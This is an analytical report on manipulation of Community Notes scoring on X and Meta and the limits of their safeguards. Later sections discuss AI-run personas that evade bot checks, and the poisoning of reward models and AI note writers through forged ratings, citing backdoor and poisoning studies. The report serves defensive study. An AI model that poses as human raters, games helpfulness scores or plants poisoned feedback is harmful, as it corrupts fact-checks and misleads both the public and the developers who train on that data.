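X delays publishing a note after it passes the scoring rules. On 3 March 2025, X introduced a minimum delay of 30 minutes for every note and raised the maximum delay for risky notes from 30 to 180 minutes. During the delay, X shows contributors a preview of the note to collect more ratings. This is meant to stop a quick burst of friendly votes from getting a note published before anyone else can object.

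X uses a statistical model to choose which notes have to wait longer. The model predicts whether a note that has reached the threshold will later lose its "helpful" status, based on critical tags, the spread of viewpoints among favourable raters and the number of each kind of rating from both camps and the centre. Two weeks after the change, X added features that measure how suddenly ratings arrive and how people have rated other notes on the same post. X releases a delayed note early if the model later predicts that the note will keep its status.

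The model can delay a note by at most three hours, and matrix factorisation still determines its final status. A manipulator with enough accounts to keep the score high can wait out the delay. The model may also have learned from earlier manipulation. Its training data include notes that reached the threshold and later lost their status, and hostile groups may have caused some of those losses. If so, the model could delay accurate notes on subjects that those groups often target.

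X locks a note's status when the note is two weeks old. This protects older notes from later campaigns, so a politician's supporters can't remove last year's corrections before an election. But notes are still open to manipulation in the first two weeks, when most posts get nearly all their attention. If a campaign promotes a forged note or suppresses a legitimate one, and the result lasts until the deadline, the lock makes it permanent. Honest raters also can't change a note's status if new evidence appears after the deadline.

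### False alarms and missed groups

X has published one figure that resembles a false-alarm rate. It calibrates the prediction model to delay no more than 60% of the notes that ultimately keep their "helpful" status, up from 25% before March 2025. X therefore accepted delaying many more good notes to catch more of the bad ones. The limit doesn't measure how many unstable notes the model misses.

There seem to be no comparable figures for correlated rater detection. Selvam and colleagues report neither how many honest people it flags nor how many coordinated groups it misses. This is a serious gap because when manipulation is rare, even a fairly accurate detector can flag mostly honest people. Suppose 1,300 of 1.3 million contributors belong to coordinated groups, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 1,170 manipulators and almost 13,000 honest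 people, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts would belong to manipulators.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a low error rate isn't necessarily reassuring. They are also a reason to rerun the score without suspicious ratings rather than punish the people who cast them. If X only checks whether a note depends on those ratings, a false alarm may delay the note but doesn't have to remove an honest person from the program.

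Outsiders could run X's public code and count the accounts it flags, but they would still need to know which ones had coordinated. A better test would use groups that investigators have identified independently, such as the five accounts that targeted notes on Conservative posts in 2024. Missing most of these groups would be good evidence that the detector has a weakness. Catching them would be weaker evidence that it works, since journalists tend to find the careless groups.

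### The price of openness and delay

According to its help page, X publishes its scoring code and ratings so that anyone can audit them. These files helped researchers find the weakness, but they can also help an attacker exploit it. X's terms forbid outsiders from training models on the text of notes, but this is unlikely to deter manipulators, who are already breaking the rules.

Publishing the code weakens some safeguards more than others. Correlated rater detection works partly because manipulators don't know what kinds of patterns it looks for, and they can learn this by reading the code. Random invitations are easier to combine with openness, because reading their code doesn't tell a manipulator whom X will invite next, as long as the draw is unpredictable.

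Outsiders also have less control than "open-source" might suggest. In its 2024 introduction to the code, X explains that it develops the scorer in a separate internal repository and exports it to GitHub, a public code-sharing site, when it deploys an update. Researchers can examine a new safeguard once it is in use, but they may not get to test it first.

So far, openness seems to have helped defenders more than attackers. It has led to several studies and at least one new defence, and no forgery is publicly known. However, the harm is harder to notice than the benefit.

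Each additional check also slows the publication of notes. The Oversight Board's *Community Notes Policy Advisory Opinion* (March 2026) cites a study in which notes on X took an average of 26 hours to appear. Adding three hours would increase that average by about 12%, but it would quadruple the wait for a note that gathers support in an hour. These fast notes have the best chance of reaching readers while a post is still spreading. Selvam and colleagues acknowledge that raising the threshold or requiring more ratings would have a similar disadvantage.

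It is harder to tell whether the safeguards have reduced the number of published notes. In X's January 2025 data, 7.9% of notes had "helpful" status, while Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* reports that 10.9% of about 2.18 million notes were visible. The two sources may count notes differently, and contributors may have changed which notes they propose. A fair test would score the same notes with and without each safeguard.

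### What Meta, TikTok and Google disclose

Meta's entry rules resemble X's. In its request for the Board's advice, Meta (2025) said that contributors must be over 18 and have an account in good standing that is at least six months old. They also need either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication, an extra login step. The request also lists a unique phone number as a requirement that deters fake accounts. This protection is weaker if people can qualify with two-factor authentication instead, since many services let users set that up with an app, without a phone number.

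Meta also counts random admission from its waitlist and the requirement for agreement across viewpoints as safeguards against coordination. The agreement requirement doesn't stop coordinated accounts that appear to come from both camps. Meta says it also limits how quickly people can submit content and blocks links to seriously harmful sites, but these measures mainly help against spam.

According to Meta, a contributor's votes start to count only after that person has submitted 10 ratings. This gives the algorithm some rating history, but an operator can meet the requirement with little effort. Contributors also can't change or withdraw a rating. This prevents them from casting a tactical vote and then removing it, but it also prevents honest raters from revising a rating when they change their minds.

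Post authors can ask Meta for an additional review of a published note. Meta then lets different contributors rate the note and removes it if they agree that it isn't helpful. If Meta chose these contributors at random, the review would have some of the benefits of solicited ratings. But the writer of a suppressed note can't request an equivalent review, so the process adds another way to remove notes and no way to restore them.

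Selvam and colleagues know of only two companies, X and Meta, that have publicly disclosed a bridging algorithm for fact-checking. Meta has disclosed little more than that it started from X's code. It hasn't published enough detail to show whether it also uses X's checks for correlated raters or solicited ratings. TikTok and Google have disclosed even less about how their systems calculate agreement, so there is no good basis for comparing their resistance to manipulation. Although secrecy may make attacks harder to plan, outsiders also have more trouble detecting them.

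### The Oversight Board's opinion

In its opinion on Meta's plans to introduce Community Notes outside the United States, the Board warned that coordinated groups, increasingly helped by AI, could use the rating system to discredit opponents or publish notes that don't reflect real agreement among contributors.

Meta told the Oversight Board that it monitors patterns in contributors' behaviour and had not detected any gaming of the program. The Board wasn't satisfied that the safeguards could handle the potential scale of gaming. It had received only high-level figures in confidence, such as the number of contributors and the average time to reach consensus, which weren't enough to test Meta's claim. Without some indication of how often the monitoring would detect gaming, finding none is also weak evidence that none occurred.

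The Board gave two specific reasons for concern. The first was Truong and colleagues' finding, from simulations, that a minority of raters could suppress targeted notes. This supports the general worry, but it is weak evidence about Meta's own defences because the simulations didn't test them. The second was that Meta doesn't lock a note until two weeks after publication, which gives a hostile group time to remove it. Locking notes earlier would help, but it would also give honest raters less time to remove a bad note.

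The Board recommended that Meta keep the program out of countries with a history of large-scale disinformation networks until data show that the safeguards work. It also advised against introducing the program in countries with an ongoing crisis or prolonged conflict, where armed groups or governments might fake agreement to make propaganda look credible. It called on Meta to give researchers data equivalent to what X provides, including the ratings on each note.

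The Board's formal recommendation was narrower, asking Meta to provide its criteria for expansion every six months, with evidence of how it had applied them to individual countries. In its June 2026 response, *Community Notes PAO*, Meta committed to implementing this in part. It promised to consider the Board's factors and keep the Board informed, but didn't commit to excluding any particular kind of country.

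By September 2026, Meta was starting tests in 16 Latin American countries, including the authoritarian states of Nicaragua and Venezuela. It plans to publish notes there only once it is confident the system works well. Meta was still working out how to share information about the program's performance, so outsiders could not yet check that judgement.

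## Can identity checks or different voting rules solve the problem?

To rule out faked agreement, a platform would have to know that each account belongs to a different person and that each person holds the viewpoint their ratings suggest. It can check that accounts belong to different people, though doing so has drawbacks. Viewpoints are much harder to check because the only evidence is behaviour that the rater chooses.

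A platform could verify every user's identity and still fail to prevent coordinated manipulation. Suppose ten supporters of the mayor have one account each and spend six months rating notes the way a critic would. All ten would pass a perfect identity check, but together they could still make the insulting fire-station note appear to have support from both sides.

### Checking that each account is a different person

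Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) how hard it is to check that participants are distinct without a central authority. In his model, computers know each other only through messages. One computer can test another by setting a task, such as a hard puzzle, that uses up an ordinary participant's resources. But a participant with ten times the minimum resources can pass as ten. If the tests happen at different times, an attacker can reuse the same resources for each test and pass as any number of participants.

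Letting existing members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If a system accepts anyone with 50 vouchers, 50 colluding members can admit as many invented newcomers as they like. Even one attacker with minimal resources can gain extra identities if members check newcomers at different times. With 1,000 honest members, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of 50 and end up with 20.

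Douceur concludes that a large system needs a trusted authority, because without one everyone would need nearly equal resources and all members would have to test all newcomers at once, which is unrealistic. Some systems depend on an authority without acknowledging it. For example, a system that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on whoever hands out the addresses. X's phone check relies on mobile carriers in the same way, so it would weaken if carriers made numbers easier to get in bulk.

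The authority also needs a way to tell people apart. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur doesn't offer one, and that in practice this requires a manual or in-person check, which can be expensive in a large system.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to certify people while keeping them anonymous. An issuer, such as a government, would check that someone is a real person who hasn't already received a credential from it. Part of the check would happen offline, such as by meeting the person or inspecting a physical document. The holder could then use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that proves a statement without revealing anything else, to show a website that they have a valid credential. Each site would see a different pseudonym, and neither the sites nor the issuer could trace someone's activity across sites,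 even if they worked together.

The proposal assumes that AI systems can't pass as people offline or break modern cryptography. If that is true, a platform could allow one account per credential and stop people it has banned from returning under a new name. Phone numbers are much weaker protection. Adler and colleagues argue that these numbers aren't scarce enough to show that two accounts belong to different people.

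However, the limit is one credential per person *per issuer*. Someone who qualifies with three issuers could open three accounts on a platform that accepts all of them. Accepting only one issuer would prevent this, but it would exclude people who can't or won't use that issuer and give the issuer power over who may take part. Adler and colleagues also warn that free expression depends on people's confidence in the system's privacy. Contributors who rate notes on government posts might lack that confidence if the government issues the credentials.

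People can also lend or sell their credentials. The proposal calls for credentials to expire or for holders to re-authenticate regularly, which would eventually cut off someone who had bought one. But the real holder could still renew the credential and rent it out again, or take money to vote as instructed.

### Voting rules that tolerate fake accounts

Another approach is to accept that some fake accounts will get through and look for a voting rule that works anyway. A rule is "false-name-proof" if nobody gains by voting more than once. When extra votes are free, the best such rule for two options is almost useless, because it picks an option if the vote is unanimous and otherwise tosses a coin, even if the votes split 100 to 1.

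Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, found that even a small cost per extra vote makes a much better rule possible. Let *c* be this cost as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. If option A is ahead and B has at least one vote, their rule picks A with probability

*min(1, 1/2 + c × (votes for A − votes for B))*

An extra vote raises A's chance of winning by at most *c*, so it is never worth more than it costs. If *c* is 0.15, a 3–2 vote for A gives it a 65% chance, and a lead of four votes makes A certain to win. Leads smaller than four votes are rare in a large electorate, so the rule nearly always picks the majority's choice.

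But the rule has to be safe against the voter with the most at stake. Suppose an extra account costs $3 and a campaign values the outcome at $30,000. Then *c* is 0.0001, and A needs a lead of 5,000 votes to be certain of winning. If a platform used this rule to decide which notes to publish, a note that won 25 to 1 would have only a 50.24% chance of being published. *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2014) extends the analysis to costs that vary with the number of accounts. If accounts get cheaper in bulk, each additional vote has to count for less.

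The 2008 rule also fails when people share costs. If the vote is tied 2–2 and *c* is 0.15, A's two supporters can split the price of an extra vote, each paying 0.075 for an improvement worth 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that withstands such groups, but it hardly responds to votes. With *c* at 0.1 and a real majority of up to two-thirds, it picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time in very large electorates. Organised campaigns can usually share costs, so this result is more relevant to them.

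Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, take a different approach, which favours the status quo. They want a rule that is "safe", meaning that Sybil accounts can't force a change that most real voters oppose, and "live", meaning that real voters can still make a change that the Sybils oppose. If Sybils make up a share σ of the voters, a proposal must receive more than

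*1/2 + σ/2*

of the votes. This covers the worst case, in which every Sybil votes for the proposal. With 10% Sybils, the threshold is 55%. If all the Sybils instead vote against the proposal, about 61% of the real voters have to support it. Once Sybils make up a third of the voters, they can block any change, even one that all the real voters want.

On Community Notes, the status quo is a post without a note, so this rule would make it hard to force a note through. A large enough group could still block one, as most of the known campaigns tried to do.

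The rule also assumes that everybody votes. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, show what happens when some honest people don't. If μ is the share of the whole population that abstains, a rule can be both safe and live only if

*3σ + 2μ < 1*

Even without Sybils, more than half the population would have to vote. On Community Notes, almost all of the 1.3 million contributors abstain on any given note.

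The condition is easier to meet if the people who vote are a random sample of the honest population. It then becomes 3σ + μ < 1, so Sybils must cast less than a third of the votes. A note with 26 honest ratings would still meet the condition with up to 12 Sybil ratings. Volunteers who choose which notes to rate aren't a random sample, but raters whom the platform invites at random could come close.

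These results concern majorities, not agreement between camps. A bridging version would probably have to meet the limit within each camp, since the Sybils could all pose as members of the camp that objects. If eight real critics of the mayor had rated a note, the limit for their camp would be three Sybils. The theorems also assume that anyone with a single account is a genuine voter, even if somebody paid for the vote.

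### Checking that a viewpoint is real

A platform can observe only what people do, so it can't detect an impostor who behaves exactly as a sincere critic of the mayor would, giving the same ratings to the same notes and the same answers on a form. It can only make the imitation harder or less useful.

When a system infers viewpoints from past ratings, as Community Notes does, imitating a viewpoint takes a fair amount of effort, and an impostor's votes may help to publish notes that real critics like. But Selvam and colleagues describe the dependence on rating history as a fundamental property of the system, so fixing a bug in the code wouldn't remove the weakness.

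A platform could simply ask raters to declare a political affiliation, but they could lie. It could also ask for evidence, such as the party registration that some US states record. This would somewhat reduce raters' privacy and exclude people who have no party or live where no such records exist. A determined impostor could also register with the other party.

Demographic quotas use facts that are easier to verify. Adler and colleagues suggest, for instance, that people could combine a personhood credential with proof of where they live without revealing who they are. But people of the same age from the same town can hold opposing views, so a campaign could fill a quota for young rural voters with those who already support it, without anyone having to lie.

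A randomly drawn panel makes a false viewpoint less useful because the impostor can't choose when to use it, though the draw doesn't verify anyone's viewpoint. If a campaign controls 1,300 of 1.3 million eligible accounts, a panel of 50 has about a 5% chance of including any of them. The campaign may do better to bribe the panel's members after the platform has drawn it. If 25 of the 50 are real critics of the mayor, 13 bribes could be enough to forge agreement on the insulting note. Keeping the members' names secret would help, although some members might offer to sell their votes.

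| How the platform assesses viewpoints | What an operator of fake accounts needs | What a campaign using real people needs |
|---|---|---|
| Past ratings | A suitable rating history for each account | Members willing to build such a history, or bribes for people who already have one |
| Declared affiliation | False answers, or false records if the platform checks | Members willing to lie or register with the other party |
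| Demographic quotas | False documents for each group | Supporters in each group |
| Random panel | A large share of the pool | A large share of the pool, or access to the panel after the draw |

Real people can defeat all four methods, but not equally easily. Declared affiliation is the weakest, because people can lie about it with one click. A random panel is the strongest against a small group that organises in advance, provided the pool is large and most invited people respond.

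### Limiting each account's influence

If a platform can't tell which accounts are honest, it could limit how much any one of them can change a score. Tournesol, a volunteer project that scores online videos for recommendation, does this with a modified median. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) develops the approach for cases where each person scores only a few of the items. In a simple version, the score is the number *s* that minimises

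*s² / (2L) + sum over all raters of |s − rating|*

The second term alone would give an ordinary median. Each rater pulls the score towards their own rating with the same force, however extreme that rating is. The first term pulls the score towards zero. At the minimum, if no rating equals the score, *s*/*L* is the number of ratings above the score minus the number below it. Adding one account can therefore move the score by at most *L*, and adding ten by at most 10*L*.

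Limiting how far each rater can move a score, by at most *L*, is useful when one person could otherwise distort an average with an absurdly high rating. It would help Community Notes less, since ratings there already range only from 0 to 1. The limit also applies to honest raters. If *L* is 0.02, it takes at least twenty people to raise a note from zero to 0.40, whether they are volunteers or sock puppets. A lower limit would make manipulation harder but leave more good notes unpublished for lack of ratings.

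Like a vote count, a single median over all raters would let the larger camp decide the outcome. A platform could avoid this by calculating a separate median for each camp and requiring both to be high, but it would then need to know which camp each rater really belongs to.

### Discounting accounts that vote together

Another option is to reduce the weight of accounts that usually vote alike. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for how much information a group of correlated answers contains. If *n* accounts have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about

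*n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

independent votes. Ten accounts with a correlation of 0.9 would count as 1.1 votes, so copying one person's opinion across ten accounts would achieve almost nothing.

The main objection is that real communities vote alike too. Under this formula, a thousand members of a religious minority whose ratings have a correlation of 0.2 would count as only five votes. An operator who varied ten Sybil accounts' ratings enough to reach the same correlation would get 3.6 votes. Each fake account would therefore count far more than each real person, and the discount would penalise people for belonging to a large group that agrees.

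One reply is that bridging-based scores already do something similar, because a thousand people who share a viewpoint provide little more evidence of broad appeal than a hundred do, and that nobody is entitled to a particular amount of influence over a fact-check. This is fairly convincing when the score estimates how widely people find a note helpful, but much less so in an election or a public consultation, where each person has a claim to an equal say.

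The platform could also discount only the similarity between votes that viewpoint doesn't explain. Ordinary partisans would then keep their weight. But Community Notes describes each person's viewpoint with a single number, so a community with an unusual position on a foreign war could still look coordinated.

Even an ideal discount might miss forged agreement. The forger gives the accounts different viewpoints, so their overall records needn't be similar. The suspicious pattern is that they usually disagree but sometimes vote together, and real opponents who sometimes agree show the same pattern. Reusing the accounts on different targets would expose them, but an operator can avoid this by using each one only a few times.

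### AI-run personas as raters

Language models can now play convincing personas, which weakens any defence that relies on human effort or human-looking behaviour. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen asked people to hold five-minute text chats with a person and a model simultaneously, then decide which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Westwood built an AI agent that answered surveys in character and passed 99.8% of the attention checks that researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents.

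Neither study tested whether a model could maintain a chosen position on Community Notes for months. But rating notes is in some ways easier than holding a conversation, because each rating is a choice among three options.

Influence operations already use AI systems to support fake personas. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that operators linked to a private Chinese technology company had used its platform in a campaign that exploited opposition to data centres through fake American personas. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread much beyond its own accounts. That limited reach is only partly reassuring for rating systems, because a rater can affect a score without having an audience.

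AI makes rating histories cheaper to fake. Selvam and colleagues price each rating at $0.05, assuming human work, and note that automation could reduce this to almost nothing, although no Community Notes product offers a public interface for submitting ratings. Automation would save little on ten accounts, because phone numbers make up most of the cost. But a person would need about 280 hours to build histories of 100 ratings for 1,000 accounts, and a model could do most of that work.

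AI also weakens some of the voting rules. Wagman and Conitzer give solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, as an example of the effort needed to cast an extra vote. Adler and colleagues report that AI systems can now solve these puzzles. As the effort per extra vote falls towards zero, the false-name-proof rule gets closer to a coin toss. Shahaf and colleagues suggest estimating the share of Sybils by sampling voters and looking at their online profiles. If AI-run profiles look genuine, the estimate will be too low, and so will the threshold based on it.

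Giving less weight to accounts that vote together also becomes less effective, because an AI model can make each account behave differently. Checks based on selfies or video calls are vulnerable, like CAPTCHAs, because AI may be able to pass them. Having a randomly selected panel vote still limits the influence of a few fake accounts, but only if the operator can't add thousands of them to the pool from which the panel is drawn.

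In-person credentials are the hardest to abuse, since a language model can't attend an appointment. However, a credential proves that a real person obtained it, but not that the person read the note or chose the rating. If X combined credentials with its random invitations, a manipulator would need 1,000 accounts at a 1% sampling rate, each belonging to a different real person. A campaign with a large following might find that many people, and each of them could let a language model choose the rating.

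## What happens when a manipulated score is used to train an AI system?

Training an AI system on a manipulated score can change what the system writes about posts that the manipulators never targeted. X already trains AI systems on Community Notes data, and AI systems now write about half of the notes that the public sees. Because the documented campaigns mostly voted notes down, manipulated scores are more likely to stop AI systems from proposing certain accurate notes than to make them publish false ones.

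### From a rating to a reward

Developers often use human ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a piece of text. They then adjust the AI system so that its text gets higher predicted ratings. They need the reward model because the AI system produces far more text during training than people could rate.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using bridging-based scores in this way, in a method called Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a draft note. The system would use these predictions to calculate the draft's expected note intercept, the main reward. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't test the method.

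Forged ratings could enter this process at three points:

- **The labels.** These are the ratings or statuses that the reward model learns to predict. If nine accounts posing as critics get the insulting fire-station note published, the training data will contain an insulting note marked as helpful.
- **The rater factors.** A sock puppet's factor describes the viewpoint that its operator imitated, so the data will contain a false example of what people with that viewpoint like.
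- **The predicted votes.** A reward model that knows raters only by their estimated viewpoint and leniency can't distinguish a sock puppet from a real critic with the same numbers. It will apply what it learned from the sock puppet to the critic.

Suppose all the mayor's supporters like insulting notes about the mayor's critics, while real critics rate them helpful 5% of the time. In the simplified example without penalties, an accurate reward model would give a new note like this an expected intercept of about 0.19. If half of the training ratings from the critics' side came from sock puppets that always approve, the model would predict 52.5% approval among critics, and the expected intercept would rise to 0.42. The AI system would then receive a high reward for writing insulting notes, even on posts that no sock puppet had rated.

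The proposed reward uses only the intercept and leaves out X's limit on the note factor. Fake accounts in the middle of the line could therefore raise the reward for a kind of note that the limit would keep from being published. Developers could fix this by adding the limit to the reward.

Li and colleagues recommend verifying that raters are separate people and limiting the influence of coordinated accounts. They also warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which an AI system learns to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. This could happen even if every rating were honest.

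### Choosing among drafts with predicted ratings

*Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses predicted ratings to choose between drafts, without training the AI that writes them. A Supernote combines several proposed notes on the same post. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini writes 100 drafts, and a second model predicts how a randomly drawn jury of past raters would rate each one. The Community Notes algorithm turns these predictions into scores. The system picks the highest-scoring draft that follows its rules on neutrality, length and links.

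The researchers trained the second model on 2.1 million public ratings. Its inputs are numerical summaries of the post and the note, along with the rater's factor and leniency. In a survey experiment with 42 participants and 100 posts, participants preferred the Supernote to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. In a follow-up, they found it more helpful than a randomly chosen draft 61.5% of the time. The follow-up better measures what the predicted ratings add, because the same AI model wrote both texts.

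Forged ratings could change only which draft this system picks, but that could matter a lot with 100 drafts. If each draft had an independent 5% chance of containing a misleading phrase that the rating model has learned to overrate, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one draft contained it, and the system would tend to pick such a draft. The chance would be lower in practice because real drafts resemble each other.

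A forger would gain little from having accounts on the jury, since a random draw from more than a million raters would rarely include any of them. The training data are easier to manipulate. De and colleagues describe selecting ratings by date and language but don't mention screening them for coordination. X's checks might not help, because they take effect when X calculates the scores and don't remove suspicious ratings from the public files.

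### AI writers on X

In July 2025, X announced that outside developers could create AI systems that propose notes. Human raters would still decide which notes to publish. X also said the raters' feedback could help develop more accurate and less biased AI agents, according to The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025).

AI writers soon produced a large share of published notes. Mantzarlis (2025) found that one AI account had written 1,143 notes since the start of September, more than twice as many as any other contributor (*An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*). AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of notes with "helpful" status from September 2025 to March 2026, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. Eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator's *8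 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

X's Community Notes team built the largest of these systems, the Community Writer, and runs it through several accounts. It produced 52% of the notes that reached "helpful" status in June 2026, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). The Community Writer uses past ratings in several ways.

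| Part of the Community Writer | What it does | How it uses ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Notable Post Model | Chooses which posts to work on | Learns from whether earlier posts received a helpful note |
| CN Grok | Researches and writes notes | Learns from what people previously found helpful |
| Helpfulness Rejector | Filters drafts | Learns to predict which notes will reach "helpful" status |
| Recent Context Rejector | Filters drafts | Compares each draft with recent successes and failures, without further training |
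| Deletion Model | Withdraws notes that are likely to fail | Learns from early ratings, grouped by the raters' viewpoints |

The Community Writer also uses Grok 4.20, a general model that writes notes from detailed instructions. Ratings therefore train some parts of the system but only select the output of other parts. Miller and colleagues don't explain exactly how they trained CN Grok, so it is unclear whether they used the reward Li and colleagues proposed.

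### How suppression could spread to new posts

Several of these parts learn from a note's final status. If a brigade succeeds in voting down an accurate note, the training data will record that note as a failure.

The Notable Post Model could carry that failure over to the same author's later posts, because one of its inputs is what happened to earlier notes on the author's posts. If a politician's supporters keep voting down notes on the politician's posts, the model may predict that the next note will fail too. The Community Writer may then not attempt that note, which would protect the post without any votes from the brigade.

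This effect could be large, because the Community Writer skips most of the posts it receives. In June, the Notable Post Model passed only 17.1% of posts in the largest feed. The system submitted a note for only 11.7% of the posts in that feed for which it drafted notes. Most of the missing notes were probably not worth publishing, but raters can't correct the system when it wrongly withholds a note, because they never see the note.

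The Community Writer doesn't apply the Notable Post Model to the smallest feed, which contains the posts with the strongest demand for a note. People can also write notes on posts that the AI ignores, so a brigade that discouraged the AI from covering a politician would still face notes from human writers. In June, 30% of posts with a helpful note had no AI-written proposal.

A few early votes can also affect an AI-written note directly, because the Deletion Model can withdraw a note after three ratings if it predicts with enough confidence that the note will fail. The model groups ratings by viewpoint, which may help it detect one-sided opposition, but Miller and colleagues don't report testing it against coordinated raters.

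The Recent Context Rejector could then reject similar drafts because of the failure. Its instructions include the 100 latest helpful notes and the 100 latest notes that raters rejected or the system deleted because of their ratings. The Community Writer had notes rated helpful on about 130 posts a day in June, so the helpful examples would change roughly daily. A forged example would therefore affect the rejector only briefly, but it could influence a trained model for much longer.

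All of these effects can occur without coordination. If one camp sincerely refuses to accept accurate notes about an election, an AI system that learns from the notes' low scores may avoid the subject, just as it might if an organised group had suppressed them.

### Writers that ratings select but don't train

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer that doesn't learn from ratings, using a language model, web searches and written instructions. It published 1,614 notes over three months. Raters near the middle of the main line of disagreement scored its notes about ten percentage points higher than human-written notes. This suggests that an AI writer can earn broad approval without training on ratings, although the researchers didn't compare it with one trained on them.

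X also prohibits outsiders from using its content or programming interfaces to train or fine-tune a foundation or frontier model. But ratings still influence outside writers through the conditions for publishing notes. X checks new AI writers with ClaimOpinion, a model it trained on rating tags and note statuses, and established writers can use the same model to test their drafts. *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* describes a bot built on Anthropic's Claude models that submits only notes that pass this evaluation.

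X then sets each AI writer's daily limit by its "hit rate", which is helpful notes minus not helpful notes, divided by the total. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500.

Suppose 15 of a writer's last 100 notes are rated helpful and three are rated not helpful. Its hit rate is 15 minus 3, divided by 100, or 12%. If a brigade pushes five of the helpful notes back to "needs more ratings", the rate drops to 7%. Under X's published formula, ignoring its separate limits on sudden changes, the number of notes the writer can propose each day would fall from 110 to 29.

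The limit also gives developers a reason to avoid subjects where their notes often fail. An AI writer that specialises in disputed election claims will probably find it harder to keep its allowance than one that corrects mislabelled animal photos. Coordinated voting could therefore change what developers build, even if they never train on the ratings.

X has also started using feedback to revise notes while people are still rating them. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) reports that in Collaborative Notes, launched in February 2026, Grok drafts a note and the community refines it through ratings and suggestions. A coordinated group might be able to directly influence a note's wording, not just block the note.

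### Votes, citations and written principles

Developers can also train AI systems on community feedback that doesn't require agreement between opposing sides. *LLUMI* (2026) used Reddit upvotes and downvotes to train a model that helps people write supportive replies about mental health. The researchers paired comments from the top 2% by score with comments from the bottom 15% in the same discussions and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. A brigade could manipulate these scores without imitating its opponents, because an upvote raises a comment's score regardless of who casts it.

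In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) also call their method Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback, but their feedback consists of citations. They trained a model on about 720,000 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair had received more citations, then used it to reward another model for proposing research ideas. Researchers could manipulate this signal by agreeing to cite each other, without needing to fake agreement between opponents.

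Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI used Polis to choose rules for an AI system, rather than to score its answers. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They turned the statements with enough support across opinion groups into a constitution, which Anthropic used to train an experimental model.

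A forged principle could affect far more answers than a forged rating on one note, because the model would apply it to many subjects. But it would also be easier to notice, because the constitution was short enough to read in full and the team edited the statements before training. The organisers also recruited the participants, so a campaign couldn't send its supporters to vote. Collective Constitutional AI was therefore probably less exposed to manipulation than a system that learns automatically from millions of volunteered ratings.

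### A small share of the data can dominate one subject

The overall share of forged labels can be misleading, because manipulators can concentrate on the subject they care about. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on 10,000 labelled notes, including 200 about the mayor's fire stations. If a group forges 100 of those 200 labels, it has forged 1% of the full dataset but half of the labels about the fire stations.

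The developer could easily miss this. Even if the reward model misjudged half of the fire-station notes, its accuracy across all 10,000 notes would fall by at most one percentage point. But an AI system trained with that model might write badly biased notes whenever someone mentioned the fire stations.

An attacker could use the same accounts to forge many labels. If each label took nine votes, nine accounts could forge 100 labels by casting 900 votes. At the $0.05 per vote that Selvam and colleagues assume, the votes would cost $45, plus the cost of the accounts. However, reusing the accounts this often would make them easier to detect.

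After removing the manipulative accounts, X could recalculate the affected notes without their forged ratings. But a model trained on those ratings would keep what it had learned until developers corrected the labels and retrained or replaced it. Since X locks a note's status after two weeks, a false status that lasts that long could remain in the training data for later versions of the model.

The AI system's own notes could also carry the error into later training data. If the next version of the Community Writer learned from all helpful notes in the same proportions as in June, about half of its examples would come from the current version. Honest raters would limit this problem by rejecting many of the bad notes the system proposed. They would be much less able to correct for notes it failed to propose, because they cannot rate a note that was never submitted.

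### What experiments with poisoned feedback show

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on forged bridging ratings. The closest evidence comes from studies that plant false feedback or documents in other kinds of training data.

In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether a single user could change a language model by giving feedback on its answers. The user asked the model to choose at random between a normal answer and a planted one, then upvoted the planted answer or downvoted the normal one. After training on this feedback, the model became more likely to give the planted answer even when nobody asked it to choose between the two. The method could teach the model invented facts and make it write insecure code.

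This supports the concern that forged feedback can affect later answers to other people. But each of the attacker's votes went directly into the training data. Forging a bridging-based label would take more work, because an attacker would first need enough approval from both sides to change a note's score. However, developers might check the labels less carefully if they trusted the score.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied whether larger models take more false data to corrupt. They planted documents that taught models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. About 250 documents were enough for models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

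A low percentage of forged data is therefore not necessarily safe. However, the trigger phrase was unusual, so almost nothing in the clean text contradicted the planted documents. Forged ratings on a political subject would compete with honest ratings on similar notes, so their share of the data on that subject would probably matter much more.

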